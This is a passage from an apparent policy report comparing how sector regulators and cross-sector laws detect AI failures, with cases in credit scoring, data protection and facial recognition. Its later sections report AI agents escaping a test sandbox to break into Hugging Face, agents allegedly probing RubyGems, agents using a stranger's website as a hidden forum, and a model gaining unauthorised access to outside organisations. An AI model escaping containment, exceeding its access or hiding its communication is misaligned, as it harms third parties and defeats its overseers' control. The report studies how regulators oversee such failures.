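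State attorneys general acted separately from the CFPB. Pennsylvania's settled with Equifax for $485,000 in March 2024, and New York's settled for $725,000 in January 2025, according to National Mortgage News' *Equifax settles complaint of coding error impacting scores*. That same month, the CFPB ordered Equifax to pay a $15 million penalty that covered the disputes as well as the scores. The order came almost three years after the error, which could have led borrowers to accept more expensive loans.

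The order requires Equifax to review system changes that could affect consumers' files and to monitor the results once the changes are made. This is a sensible remedy for unexpected failures because it doesn't depend on predicting the next bug. However, Equifax does the monitoring itself and sends the CFPB a yearly compliance report, which it must swear is accurate under penalty of perjury.

### Upstart: an experiment from outside

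Outsiders can sometimes test a credit model without seeing the lender's records. Upstart, an online lending platform, uses machine learning and information about applicants' education to approve and price loans. The Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, requested dozens of loan offers from Upstart as the same fictional man, a 24-year-old financial analyst in New York who earned $50,000. It changed only his college (KPBS, 2020).

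In February 2020, the Student Borrower Protection Center reported that the fictional borrower would pay $3,499 more over a five-year loan as a graduate of Howard, a historically Black university, than as a graduate of New York University (*New Report Finds Educational Redlining Penalizes Borrowers Who Attended Community Colleges*). Because nothing else in the application changed, the college was the likely cause of the difference. But the method can vary only what the application form asks for, and it can't show how real Black applicants fare overall. Upstart disputed the findings.

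The CFPB was well placed to investigate this earlier. In 2017 it gave Upstart a no-action letter, a form of assurance about enforcement, on condition that the company regularly report lending and compliance information. Its staff may have examined the effect of education data in those reports. But the public scrutiny came from the advocacy group's experiment, which prompted letters from senators and talks between Upstart and its critics.

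In December 2020 Upstart agreed to let Relman Colfax, a civil rights law firm, act as an independent monitor. The firm had much more access to the model and data than the advocacy group, and it took no position on the group's experiment. It found no evidence that any single input was a close proxy for race, but it found a significant disparity in approvals for Black applicants. It also identified an alternative model that would probably have reduced the disparity while remaining viable. The experiment had identified a company worth investigating, but not necessarily the mechanism behind the disparity.

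The monitor's own tests covered only individual inputs. Machine-learning models combine inputs internally, and a combination can act as a proxy for race even if none of its parts does. The tests could therefore have missed the proxies that people are least likely to anticipate.

Upstart also updated its model before the monitor, Relman Colfax, had finished the analysis for its third report. Relman Colfax therefore recommended applying the same tests to later versions instead of adopting the alternative it had found. Upstart accepted nearly all of the monitor's recommendations during the project. In a statement quoted in National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*, the company called lower approval rates for Black applicants "an industry-wide challenge."

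The two sides never agreed on how accurate an alternative model has to be. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a lender's model scores 80 on a measure of accuracy, with a margin of error of 1, and a fairer model scores 79.5. The monitor would treat the two as comparable because the difference is within the margin. Upstart argued that this approach would reduce accuracy unacceptably. The monitor conceded that a court might require equal scores, but warned that lenders might then rarely, if ever, adopt a fairer model.

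### Earnest: a reason missing from the menu

Massachusetts's case against the student lender Earnest also concerned applicants' colleges. Until September 2017, Earnest's model for refinancing student loans used the cohort default rate, which measures how often a college's former students default. The Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, which settled the case, alleges that using this rate penalized Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones, and that Earnest never tested its models for disparate impact. Earnest denies the allegations.

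The refusal notices should have given applicants a clue, but employees had to select the reasons for each refusal from a drop-down menu, and some versions left out educational factors that the models used. If the real reason was missing, the employee chose another. Someone who was refused a loan partly because of a college's default rate could therefore receive a notice that didn't mention it.

The state also alleges that Earnest designed a later model, at least in part, to replicate earlier lending decisions. Any bias in those decisions could have passed into the new model.

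The risk was not novel. A 2020 review by U.S. senators that covered Earnest and Upstart had flagged cohort default rates as a possible source of discrimination. Massachusetts Attorney General's *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025) dates the settlement to 10 July 2025, nearly eight years after Earnest stopped using the rate. It doesn't state when the investigation began or what prompted it, so how the problem was detected and how long that took are unknown.

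The case is hard to attribute to either approach alone. The attorney general relied on the state's Consumer Protection Act, a horizontal law that covers any trade or commerce, but many of the alleged violations were breaches of ECOA, a sector law. In Europe, important challenges to credit scores have instead come under data protection law.

Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million, stop using cohort default rates and school rankings, and test its models every year. It must also test them after certain events, such as a model update, which is when the failures at Waymo and Equifax began. The attorney general will receive reports for several years and can demand raw data, so state officials could repeat the tests.

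No reporting trigger applied in any of these cases. The table compares them on the other four measures.

| Case | Detection channel | Detection lag | Who diagnosed the problem | Check on the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card and auto lenders | Inspection | Unknown | CFPB examiners | Examiners reviewed some responses |
| Apple Card | Social media complaints | Under a month | State regulator, which found no unlawful bias | No model fix ordered |
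| Equifax | Not stated, but the press covered it first | About 10 months | The company | Yearly sworn reports to the CFPB |
| Upstart | Advocacy group's experiment | None to measure, as the monitoring was private | Independent monitor | Monitor's reports until March 2024 |
| Earnest | Not stated | Unknown | State attorney general (allegations denied) | Annual tests and reports to the state |

### The end of the federal disparate-impact rule

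Regulation B had contained a disparate-impact standard, known as the "effects test," since 1977. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* explains that an April 2025 executive order directed federal agencies to eliminate disparate impact from their guidance, regulations and enforcement. The CFPB proposed removing the test that November and received roughly 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026). It published the final rule on 22 April 2026, effective 21 July. The agency now holds that ECOA doesn't authorize disparate-impact claims.

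Deliberate discrimination is still illegal, and lenders must still give accurate reasons for refusing credit. KPMG (2026) notes that the Fair Housing Act and state laws on disparate impact are also unchanged. American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* lists California, Massachusetts and New Jersey among the states with strict rules, and predicts lawsuits against the CFPB. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) says it is unclear whether courts will accept the bureau's interpretation.

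The legal case for the change rests on the wording of ECOA, which forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race and other characteristics. The CFPB concludes that this phrase doesn't refer to the effects of a lender's actions. The bureau also points out that the Supreme Court has not held that every antidiscrimination law allows disparate-impact claims, according to Winthrop & Weinstine's *CFPB Finalizes Rule to Eliminate Disparate Impact from Regulation B* (2026). Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) welcomes the end of what it sees as well-intentioned theories that went beyond the law's clear language and did not require demonstrable causation. The National Consumer Law Center replies in its analysis that Congress, the courts and regulators had consistently supported the old reading for 50 years.

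There is also a practical argument for the change. In Relman Colfax's experience, credit models not unusually show a significant disparity for at least one protected group. Finding a disparity is therefore a poor guide to which models are faulty, and the Apple Card investigation shows how much work it can take to reach an innocent explanation. The cost of searching for alternatives might also discourage lenders from trying new models that could help people with short credit histories. However, the test's second and third questions are meant to separate justified disparities from avoidable ones. CFPB examiners who asked the third question found apparently better alternatives for most of the models they reviewed.

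Whatever its legal merits, the change removes a reason to test lending models for disparities. Examiners compared approval rates because a gap could be evidence of a violation. If it no longer can be, they have little basis for asking a lender to calculate the gap or search for a fairer model. Lenders also have less reason to pay for such tests, and some may worry that a written record of a disparity would help someone sue them under state law. With less testing, regulators will find fewer disparities even if the models get worse.

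This loss matters especially for novel failures, because most of them are unintended. A rule against deliberate discrimination gives people little reason to examine a model that has learned something strange from its data. Comparing groups can also reveal faults that have little to do with discrimination. For example, if a bug like the one at Equifax mainly affected people with short credit histories, the first sign might be an unexpected gap between younger and older borrowers.

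The CFPB's rule weakens inspection, the channel that had worked best in credit, while the FDA's 2026 policy on clinical software gave up some reports from manufacturers. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) describes the rule as part of wider moves to curb fair lending supervision and enforcement, so examiners may also have fewer chances to find practices that remain illegal. States can still look for disparities, but their reach is narrower. Massachusetts can demand Earnest's data on its own residents, whereas a CFPB examiner could compare a lender's applicants nationwide.

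## What have cross-sector laws caught so far?

Horizontal laws have so far caught few AI failures before someone outside government noticed them. The EU AI Act will require companies to monitor high-risk systems and report serious incidents, but these duties are untested because the EU has postponed the rules they depend on. Data protection, equality and consumer laws have been applied to AI failures, but in the best-known cases a refused customer, a user or a journalist usually noticed the problem first, and officials then investigated it or decided what the law required. Makers of the most capable AI models already have to report serious incidents to the EU. OpenAI reported one incident in 2026 but not another, which independent researchers later revealed.

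### What the AI Act will require companies to watch and report

Article 72 requires the provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that developed it, to carry out post-market monitoring by collecting and analysing data on the system's performance throughout its life. Where relevant, this includes how the system interacts with other AI systems. The duty doesn't depend on an accident or a complaint, so it is the part of the Act best suited to catching failures that nobody has described. A provider that monitored carefully could notice a slow decline in accuracy that no single doctor or borrower would see.

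The Commission was originally going to impose a standard monitoring plan. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, removed that power and instead requires guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. Companies can therefore design monitoring that suits their products, but regulators will find it harder to compare results if every company measures errors differently.

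Under *Article 73*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the provider must also report serious incidents to the authority in the country where they occurred. A serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these outcomes:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
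- serious harm to property or the environment

The provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system probably played a part, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", a breach of EU law that harms consumers in several countries. The deadline for NHTSA's crash reports also runs from the day the company finds out.

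The European Commission published draft guidance on these reports on 26 September 2025, almost eight weeks after the Act's deadline for the final guidance. The draft, *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), describes the first aim of reporting as an early warning system that lets authorities identify harmful patterns. *EU AI Act unpacked #30*, a summary of the draft by the law firm Freshfields, explains that an AI error can be reportable even if a person made the final decision, such as when a program wrongly classifies a patient as low risk and a doctor misses the patient's condition as a result. Reporting such errors would help with a problem in American device reports, where the doctor's role can hide the software's mistake.

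The draft sets a higher bar for violations of fundamental rights, which providers must report only if they are serious and affect many people. One example is a credit-scoring system that excludes applicants because of their names or neighbourhoods. A provider can't report such a violation until it has compared many applicants, so the reporting duty in Article 73 depends heavily on the monitoring in Article 72. The amending regulation makes the comparison easier by letting companies process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, where strictly necessary to detect bias, but this permission doesn't by itself oblige them to look for bias.

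Equifax's 2022 scoring error would be a difficult case under these rules. Wrong scores for hundreds of thousands of people might breach data protection law's duty to keep personal data accurate, and data protection is a fundamental right in the EU. However, Freshfields' examples of rights violations all involve discrimination, and a company could argue that a server bug is different.

Under Article 73, a provider investigating an incident must also inform the authorities before it alters the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the cause. Waymo, by contrast, had finished updating its cars before it filed the school-bus recall. Once an authority receives a report, it has seven days to take appropriate measures, and it must notify the Commission immediately whether or not it has acted. The Commission should therefore learn of every reported incident, although no body has a mandate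 to combine the reports.

### Narrower reporting where sector law already applies

If a provider of certain high-risk systems, including those for credit scoring, already has equivalent reporting duties under another EU law, Article 73 of the AI Act will require it to report only breaches of fundamental rights. The same limit applies to medical devices. If a hospital program misread a scan and a patient was injured as a result, the provider would report it under device law, but if the program systematically failed patients of one ethnicity, the provider could report that under the AI Act.

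This avoids duplicate paperwork, but it could split the evidence about a single failure. If a diagnostic program learned to rely on skin tone, for example, device regulators might receive reports of individual missed diagnoses, while the discrimination report would go to whichever authority the country has chosen. The Commission's draft form has a field for related reports under other laws, which would help officials connect the two if the company fills it in.

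The Act treats the three industries differently:

| | Driverless cars | Diagnostic software | Credit scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place in the Act | Annex I, Section B | Annex I, Section A | Annex III |
| Do Articles 72 and 73 apply? | No | Yes, if the software is high-risk | Yes |
| What the company must report under Article 73 | Nothing | Breaches of fundamental rights | All serious incidents, or only breaches of fundamental rights if equivalent duties exist |
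| Start of high-risk rules | Through vehicle law | 2 August 2028 | 2 December 2027 |

The Act leaves cars largely to type-approval, the system under which Europe approves types of vehicle before manufacturers can sell them. Vehicle law is due to match the requirements in Articles 8 to 15 of the Act, which cover matters such as risk management, logs and human oversight. Those requirements do not include monitoring after sale or incident reporting, although the EU's 2022 approval rules for fully automated vehicles have their own reporting duties.

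The amendment moved machinery from Section A to Section B, so the Act's high-risk duties will no longer apply to it directly. But the amendment also ordered the Commission to write the substance of Articles 72 and 73 into machinery law by 2 August 2028. The EU could have given the same instruction for cars, but it did not.

Medical devices stayed in Section A. The amendment lets the Commission switch off some of the Act's requirements where device law is at least as protective, but does not let it limit Articles 72 and 73. Diagnostic software will therefore remain subject to both sets of monitoring duties, with the narrower reporting described above.

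### Why these duties have no track record

The amending regulation doesn't give a new date for Articles 72 and 73, which formally began to apply on 2 August 2026. But it delayed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so on the most natural reading the two articles don't cover any systems yet. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes on euaiact.com, calculates the delay as 16 months for uses such as credit scoring and 12 months for AI in regulated products. The EU said it delayed the rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

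Even after those dates, many systems will remain outside the rules. The Act covers a high-risk system already on the market only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A bank could therefore keep using a scoring model released in November 2027 without its provider having to monitor it or report on it under the Act. Small updates can cause serious failures, as the Equifax bug showed, but they may not count as significant design changes.

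### Credit scores under data protection and equality law

Complaints from individuals have brought credit scoring under older European laws. In 2018 a lender refused a loan to a German applicant after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, the country's largest credit bureau. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. That July, the bureau described its methods in general terms but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. The applicant complained to the data protection authority of the state of Hesse, which rejected the complaint in June 2020.

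The applicant went to court, and the case reached the EU's Court of Justice. The GDPR restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that significantly affect someone. SCHUFA argued that it only produced a score and that the lender made the decision. On 7 December 2023, the court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. If the court had accepted SCHUFA's argument, neither company might have had to answer for the automated step.

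The ruling matters for accountability, but it didn't uncover a fault in SCHUFA's model. More than five years after the applicant's request, the court decided what the law required of a practice that was already well known. It never tested whether the scores were accurate or fair.

A second case, against the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet Austria, did more to help people find errors. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court that referred the case noted that the information the bureau had disclosed seemed to contradict this, because it suggested that the customer's credit was good. An Austrian court found in October 2019 that the bureau had not explained its assessment adequately, but the dispute continued over what it had to disclose.

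On 27 February 2025 the Court of Justice held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the bureau had actually applied. A complex formula would not be enough. A useful explanation might describe how the result would have changed if some of the customer's data had been different. If the bureau believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the authority or court, which decides how much the customer can see.

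Such an explanation could expose an obvious mistake, such as a missing payment record or someone else's address. It is much less useful for finding a disparity between groups, and the ruling doesn't require anyone to collect the explanations and look for a pattern.

A case before Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal is a better example of officials finding out what a model was doing. In July 2015 a credit company refused a man credit for an online purchase of building materials, although he had no record of missed payments. He complained to the Non-Discrimination Ombudsman, who took the case to the tribunal. The company had scored him using statistics about groups of people instead of examining his own income and finances. It gave men fewer points than women, and Finnish speakers fewer points than Swedish speakers.

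The tribunal concluded in March 2018 that the applicant would have received the credit if he had been a woman or a native Swedish speaker. It prohibited the practice and threatened the company with a €100,000 fine if it continued. The applicant supplied the first clue, but he could not have known how many points each group received. Officials looked into one refusal and found a systematic problem.

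Finnish law already prohibited discrimination on these grounds, so the failure was not novel. It was also unusually easy to demonstrate, because the company used gender and language directly and changing one answer changed the decision. A modern model might reproduce the same disparity through hundreds of inputs without using gender, and a single complaint would then reveal much less. The ombudsman would then need data on many applicants and people able to analyse it, as CFPB examiners had.

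The AI Act may eventually help with the first of these. Article 77 lets equality and other rights bodies obtain documents that companies must keep about high-risk systems. Under the 2026 amendment, these bodies ask the system's supervising authority, which must get the documents from the company if necessary. This gives equality bodies a way to get technical evidence, but they still have to suspect a problem before they know what to ask for.

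### ChatGPT and Rite Aid: failures with no obvious sector regulator

The Italian data protection authority acted much faster against ChatGPT. On 20 March 2023 a software bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. It also exposed some payment details of about 1.2% of the paying subscribers active during a nine-hour period. Users noticed the stray titles, and the press reported them. On 30 March the authority, citing media coverage of the service, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy.

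The ten-day lag is shorter than NHTSA's 25 days for the school bus failure, which the press also reported first. The Italian authority found in 2024 that OpenAI had not notified it of the data leak, a decision that OpenAI challenged in court. EU law has had a clear trigger for reporting data breaches since 2018, but even that may not have brought the leak to the authority's attention.

Besides citing the leak in its order, the authority objected that OpenAI had no apparent legal basis for training on people's data, did not check users' ages, and sometimes gave false information about real people. The last of these was arguably the most novel failure in the case, because a language model may produce the same falsehood again in different words, which could make it harder to correct than a newspaper's error.

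ChatGPT had been public for four months, and no sector regulator was responsible for chatbots. Data protection law let an existing authority act without waiting for a new law or deciding which industry the product belonged to. This is the strongest evidence here that horizontal law can reach a new kind of product quickly.

The order brought the service's inaccurate statements about people to official attention but did not remove their cause. OpenAI restored the service in Italy on 28 April after adding privacy information, an age check and ways for people to object to the use of their data. It told the authority that it could not, at the time, correct the inaccurate statements, but it offered to delete information instead.

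In the United States, the FTC's case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid also concerned technology without a dedicated regulator. From 2012 to 2020, Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of stores to identify people it suspected of shoplifting or other misconduct. The FTC's complaint, filed on 19 December 2023, alleged that the system produced thousands of false matches. Employees followed customers, accused them in front of others or searched them, including an 11-year-old girl.

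The FTC alleged in its complaint that Rite Aid's system generated more than 900 alerts for a single person's image at over 130 stores in five days. No one could have visited all those stores in that time, so some of the alerts must have been false. The FTC also alleged that false matches were more likely in stores in mostly Black and Asian communities, and that Rite Aid had neither tested the system's accuracy before using it nor tracked how often it was wrong. Rite Aid disagreed with the allegations and said it had stopped using the technology more than three years earlier.

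The FTC filed its complaint more than 11 years after Rite Aid began using the technology and more than three years after Reuters published an investigation of it in July 2020. The practice was already public, but as in the Finnish case, the case revealed facts that weren't. The FTC used internal records that no customer could have obtained, and these showed the scale of the errors and their uneven distribution.

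Rite Aid agreed to a five-year ban on using facial recognition for security or surveillance. The ban guarded against a repeat at one company but came too late to help the people the system had misidentified. A customer wrongly accused by a guard may complain to the store manager without learning that software was involved. Consumer law did not require Rite Aid to count those complaints and report the total to the FTC.

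In the table, an authority's rejection of a complaint counts as a formal action. "Found" means that officials established an important part of the failure that outsiders had not already published.

| Case | Detection channel | Detection lag | Found or ruled on? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCHUFA | Applicant's complaint | About 23 months from SCHUFA's refusal to explain fully | Ruled on a known practice |
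| Dun & Bradstreet Austria | Customer's complaint | Unknown | Ruled on the right to an explanation |
| Finnish credit company | Applicant's complaint | At most 32 months | Found the discriminatory scoring |
| ChatGPT in Italy | Media reports | 10 days from the data leak | Responded to a known leak and raised further problems |
| Rite Aid | Not stated, but the press covered it first | More than 11 years from first use | Found the scale and pattern of false matches |

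### Incident reports from the makers of the most capable models

Another part of the AI Act has applied since August 2025. It requires makers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to follow additional safety rules. These include a duty to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. As of July 2025, only China and the EU had adopted reporting mandates for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025).

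The EU's voluntary code of practice for these companies, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, sets more precise deadlines. For example, a company should report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved. The Commission has published a reporting form and said that filing it is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies less reluctant to report an event before they understand it.

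The first major test came on 16 July 2026, when Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that the company had contained the attack and told law enforcement, but did not know who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI announced that models it was testing had escaped their sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep them from reaching outside systems. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the agents had carried out tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend.

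Hugging Face detected the intrusion, and OpenAI explained it and notified the AI Office. A regulator therefore learned of a serious and unusual failure through the reporting system, although Hugging Face had made the attack public before OpenAI publicly identified itself as the source. Researchers had warned for years that a model might escape a test, but no car, medical device or credit regulator had a form for reporting such an incident.

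Lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the incident. The AI Act exempts testing and development before a model goes on the market, and Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, argues that OpenAI therefore probably had no duty to report it. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, consider the incident reportable but warn that future ones may not be. Euronews (2026), in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, also asks whether the Act covers models that escape a testing environment.

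The exemption is sensible in that a failed laboratory test usually harms nobody, but it is harder to defend once the model has reached another company's live systems. The Act excludes real-world testing from the exemption, though it is debatable whether an accidental escape counts as such a test. A broad exemption would make novel failures especially easy to miss, because a developer may first encounter a new model's strangest behaviour while testing it.

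The RubyGems incident shows what can happen when a company decides that an event isn't reportable. In September 2026, independent security researchers revealed that OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. They alleged that the agents had tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal incident report (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*).

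OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the alleged attempts to exploit security flaws. It had also not reported an incident in which its agents used a German-language website as an improvised discussion forum. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be interpreting "serious incidents" fairly narrowly. The law doesn't make entirely clear how serious an incident must be, so the lack of reports doesn't prove a violation.

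Relying on the company's judgment can leave early warnings unreported. An agent that uses a stranger's website to communicate may do little damage, but the behaviour could be an early sign of the same problem that later causes a break-in. If companies report only the break-in, the AI Office loses the chance to connect it to earlier, milder events. About four months passed between the RubyGems activity and its public disclosure.

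The AI Office sent its first formal information requests to model makers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October the Commission confirmed that it had sent requests about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises Euronews' reporting, links the requests to the Hugging Face attack and to an incident in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

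The AI Office reportedly sent those requests after finding the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. If the August requests covered the Hugging Face attack, the detection lag was about six weeks, which is reasonably quick for a new regulator. But an information request doesn't establish the cause or confirm that the company has fixed it. No incident report filed under the model rules appears to be public, so outsiders can't check how complete OpenAI's account was or tell how many less prominent incidents companies have reported.

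California offers even less to judge. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers of the most advanced models must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The public can also report incidents, so the state doesn't have to rely entirely on the companies.

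The law's definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It includes catastrophic harm, a loss of control that causes death or injury, and some cases of a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face attack may not have qualified because it caused no reported injury, even though an AI system broke into another company.

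No incident reports under SB 53 appear to be public. The law exempts them from California's public records rules, and the state's first anonymised summary is not due until 2027.

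## Can the two records be fairly compared?

Sector regulators seem to have the better record, because they more often learned of failures through channels the law had created and usually acted sooner. But most of that lead comes from road safety, and the three industries differ from each other about as much as sector law differs from horizontal law. The largest relevant study of AI incidents doesn't settle the question either, because part of its main result follows from how it measured monitoring.

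### The cases side by side

The first 16 cases in the table arose mainly under sector law and the last seven under horizontal law. "Not stated" means public documents don't show how a regulator first learned of the failure.

| Case | Detection channel | Reporting trigger | Detection lag | Who diagnosed the cause | Check on the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla Autopilot at emergency scenes | Not stated | None until June 2021 | About 3 years 7 months | NHTSA | Recall query |
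| Tesla FSD in poor visibility | Mandatory report | Crash | 324 days | NHTSA, still investigating | Not yet |
| Tesla FSD traffic violations | Mostly complaints | Mostly none | Unknown | Still under investigation | Not yet |
| Waymo and school buses | Press | None | 25 days | Waymo | Recall query a year later |
| Waymo remote worker's error | School district's complaint | None | 11 days | NTSB (preliminary) | No specific fix known |
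| Waymo collision with a child | Mandatory report | Crash | 5 days | Still under investigation | No fix ordered |
| Waymo in closed freeway lanes | Not stated | None | Unknown | Waymo | State ban after it recurred |
| Waymo and police hand signals | Not stated | Probably the collision | Unknown | Waymo | Unknown |
| Cruise dragging | Mandatory report, incomplete | Crash | 14 days | Cruise | None, as Cruise closed |
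| TruDi | Device reports | Injury or malfunction | Unknown | Nobody (cause disputed) | None known |
| Epic sepsis model | Outside researchers | None | No known action | Researchers | Researchers |
| Card and auto lenders | Inspection | None | Unknown | CFPB | Partial, by examiners |
| Apple Card | Complaints | None | Under a month | State regulator, which found no bias | No model fix ordered |
| Equifax | Not stated | None | About 10 months | Equifax | Yearly sworn reports |
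| Upstart | Outside experiment | None | None to measure | Independent monitor | Monitor's reports |
| Earnest | Not stated | None | Unknown | State (allegations denied) | Annual tests |
| SCHUFA | Complaint | None | About 23 months | Nobody tested the model | None |
| Dun & Bradstreet Austria | Complaint | None | Unknown | Nobody tested the model | None |
| Finnish credit company | Complaint | None | At most 32 months | Ombudsman and tribunal | Threat of a fine |
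| ChatGPT in Italy | Press | Data breach | 10 days | OpenAI | None known for the leak |
| Rite Aid | Not stated | None | More than 11 years | FTC | Five-year ban |
| Hugging Face attack | Company's report | Disputed | Perhaps six weeks | OpenAI | None public |
| RubyGems | Outside researchers | Disputed | Unknown | Disputed | None public |

Sorting the cases by detection channel gives these totals:

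| How the failure first reached a regulator | Sector law | Horizontal law |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory report | 4 | 1 |
| Complaint | 3 | 3 |
| Inspection | 1 | 0 |
| Company's own monitoring | 0 | 0 |
| Press | 1 | 1 |
| Outside researchers | 2 | 1 |
| Not stated | 5 | 1 |

Two of the mandatory reports are debatable. Lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face attack, and in the TruDi case journalists found the pattern in the reports. The zeros for companies' own monitoring are also slightly misleading. Waymo and Equifax both noticed their failures internally, but neither had a duty to tell a regulator straight away.

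Among the 17 cases with a known channel, mandatory reports and inspections account for five of the 11 under sector law and one of the six under horizontal law. This difference could be due to chance. If the six cases attributed to mandatory reports and inspections had been distributed at random among the 17, at least five would have fallen under sector law about 26% of the time.

The cases are failures that somebody documented in enough detail to trace, not a random sample, and Waymo alone accounts for five of the 16 under sector law. Adding one more investigation would change the totals. In December 2022, for instance, a review of mandatory crash reports led NHTSA to investigate Cruise cars that braked too hard or became stuck, according to *Automated Driving System (ADS)* (2024).

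Horizontal regulators may have caught failures that left no public trace. The European Commission says that since August 2025 its AI Office has received information from the makers of the most advanced models and held "technical compliance dialogues" with them. If officials noticed a strange failure in those meetings, outsiders would probably never hear of it, whereas NHTSA publishes a document for each investigation.

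Among cases where the detection lag is known, the median is under a month for sector law and as much as 23 months for horizontal law. But six of the eight known lags under sector law concern road vehicles, so its median is weak evidence of how quickly it detects failures in medicine or credit.

A short lag between a failure and an investigation can also make a regulator look more effective than it was, because the investigation may concern a different problem. NHTSA's *Automated Driving System* (2025) shows that the agency began investigating Cruise on 16 October 2023, two weeks after one of the company's cars dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. NHTSA had received two crash reports and found two public accounts of Cruise cars encroaching on people in crosswalks, so it investigated whether the cars were careful enough around pedestrians. Three weeks later, Cruise issued a recall over what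 a car did after it had hit someone.

### A study of 480 incidents

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures, offers a much larger sample. In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) started with the database's 1,365 records and kept those from 2020 to 2026. They removed deliberate misuse, misinformation, scams and other cases with little bearing on how companies monitor their products, which left 480 incidents.

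The researchers then used automated text analysis to look for signs that each company had met nine provisions from the AI Act, the GDPR and a voluntary framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Only 24 of the 480 incidents (5%) were discovered through internal monitoring. Of those 24, 87.5% showed full or partial compliance with the AI Act's duty of post-market monitoring, compared with 5.3% of the other 456.

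Part of this striking gap comes from how the incidents were coded. To judge whether a company had monitored its system, the researchers combined keywords about monitoring with the database's record of how the failure was found. An incident marked as internally detected therefore already had some of the evidence needed to pass. If reports on both groups mentioned monitoring equally often, in 5% of cases, counting internal detection as evidence would still push the score for internally detected incidents towards 100%.

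Some of the gap may be real. Three of the 24 incidents did not pass, so internal detection alone was not always enough. Still, the gap shrinks from 82 percentage points to 38 under the NIST framework, where the score also depends on factors such as recalls and public disclosure. The researchers' significance test shows that chance is a very unlikely explanation, but it can't distinguish a real effect from one built into the measure. Recoding the incidents without the detection record would show how much of the gap remains.

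The monitoring duty is also an awkward standard for the study to use, because it did not bind these companies. Some of the incidents happened years before the EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, and Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) notes that the EU has since postponed the Act's main requirements for high-risk systems. The study classes 77.1% of the incidents as non-compliant with the duty, but the researchers say this is not a legal finding. The figure is therefore better read as the share of incidents in which the public record showed no monitoring.

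Public reports are a poor guide to what happens inside a company. Waymo's own monitoring detected one of the school-bus incidents, for example, but this became public only with the recall in December 2025. Anyone coding the case from October's news would have recorded external detection and no sign of monitoring. Similarly, the study found evidence of a data protection impact assessment in only 0.4% of incidents, but companies seldom publish these assessments.

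The figure of 5% has the same weakness, which Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge. In an invented example, companies find 500 of 1,000 failures and outsiders find the other 500. If 5% of the failures found by companies and 95% of those found by outsiders become public, a database would contain 25 internal detections and 475 external ones. Internal monitoring would appear to catch 5% of failures when it caught half.

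The study also doesn't compare the two kinds of law. It tests no sector rules, and its 456 "external" detections group regulators with journalists, users, researchers and lawsuits. Finding a faulty model would count as an external detection whether a bank examiner uncovered it or a reporter stumbled on it.

The study does support the more modest conclusion that failures the public knows about usually came to light outside the company. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, which summarises a discussion among 36 experts in December 2025, also says that incidents surface mainly through journalism, social media and litigation. But these experts presumably know the same public cases, so their agreement adds only a little evidence.

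### Other explanations for the sector regulators' lead

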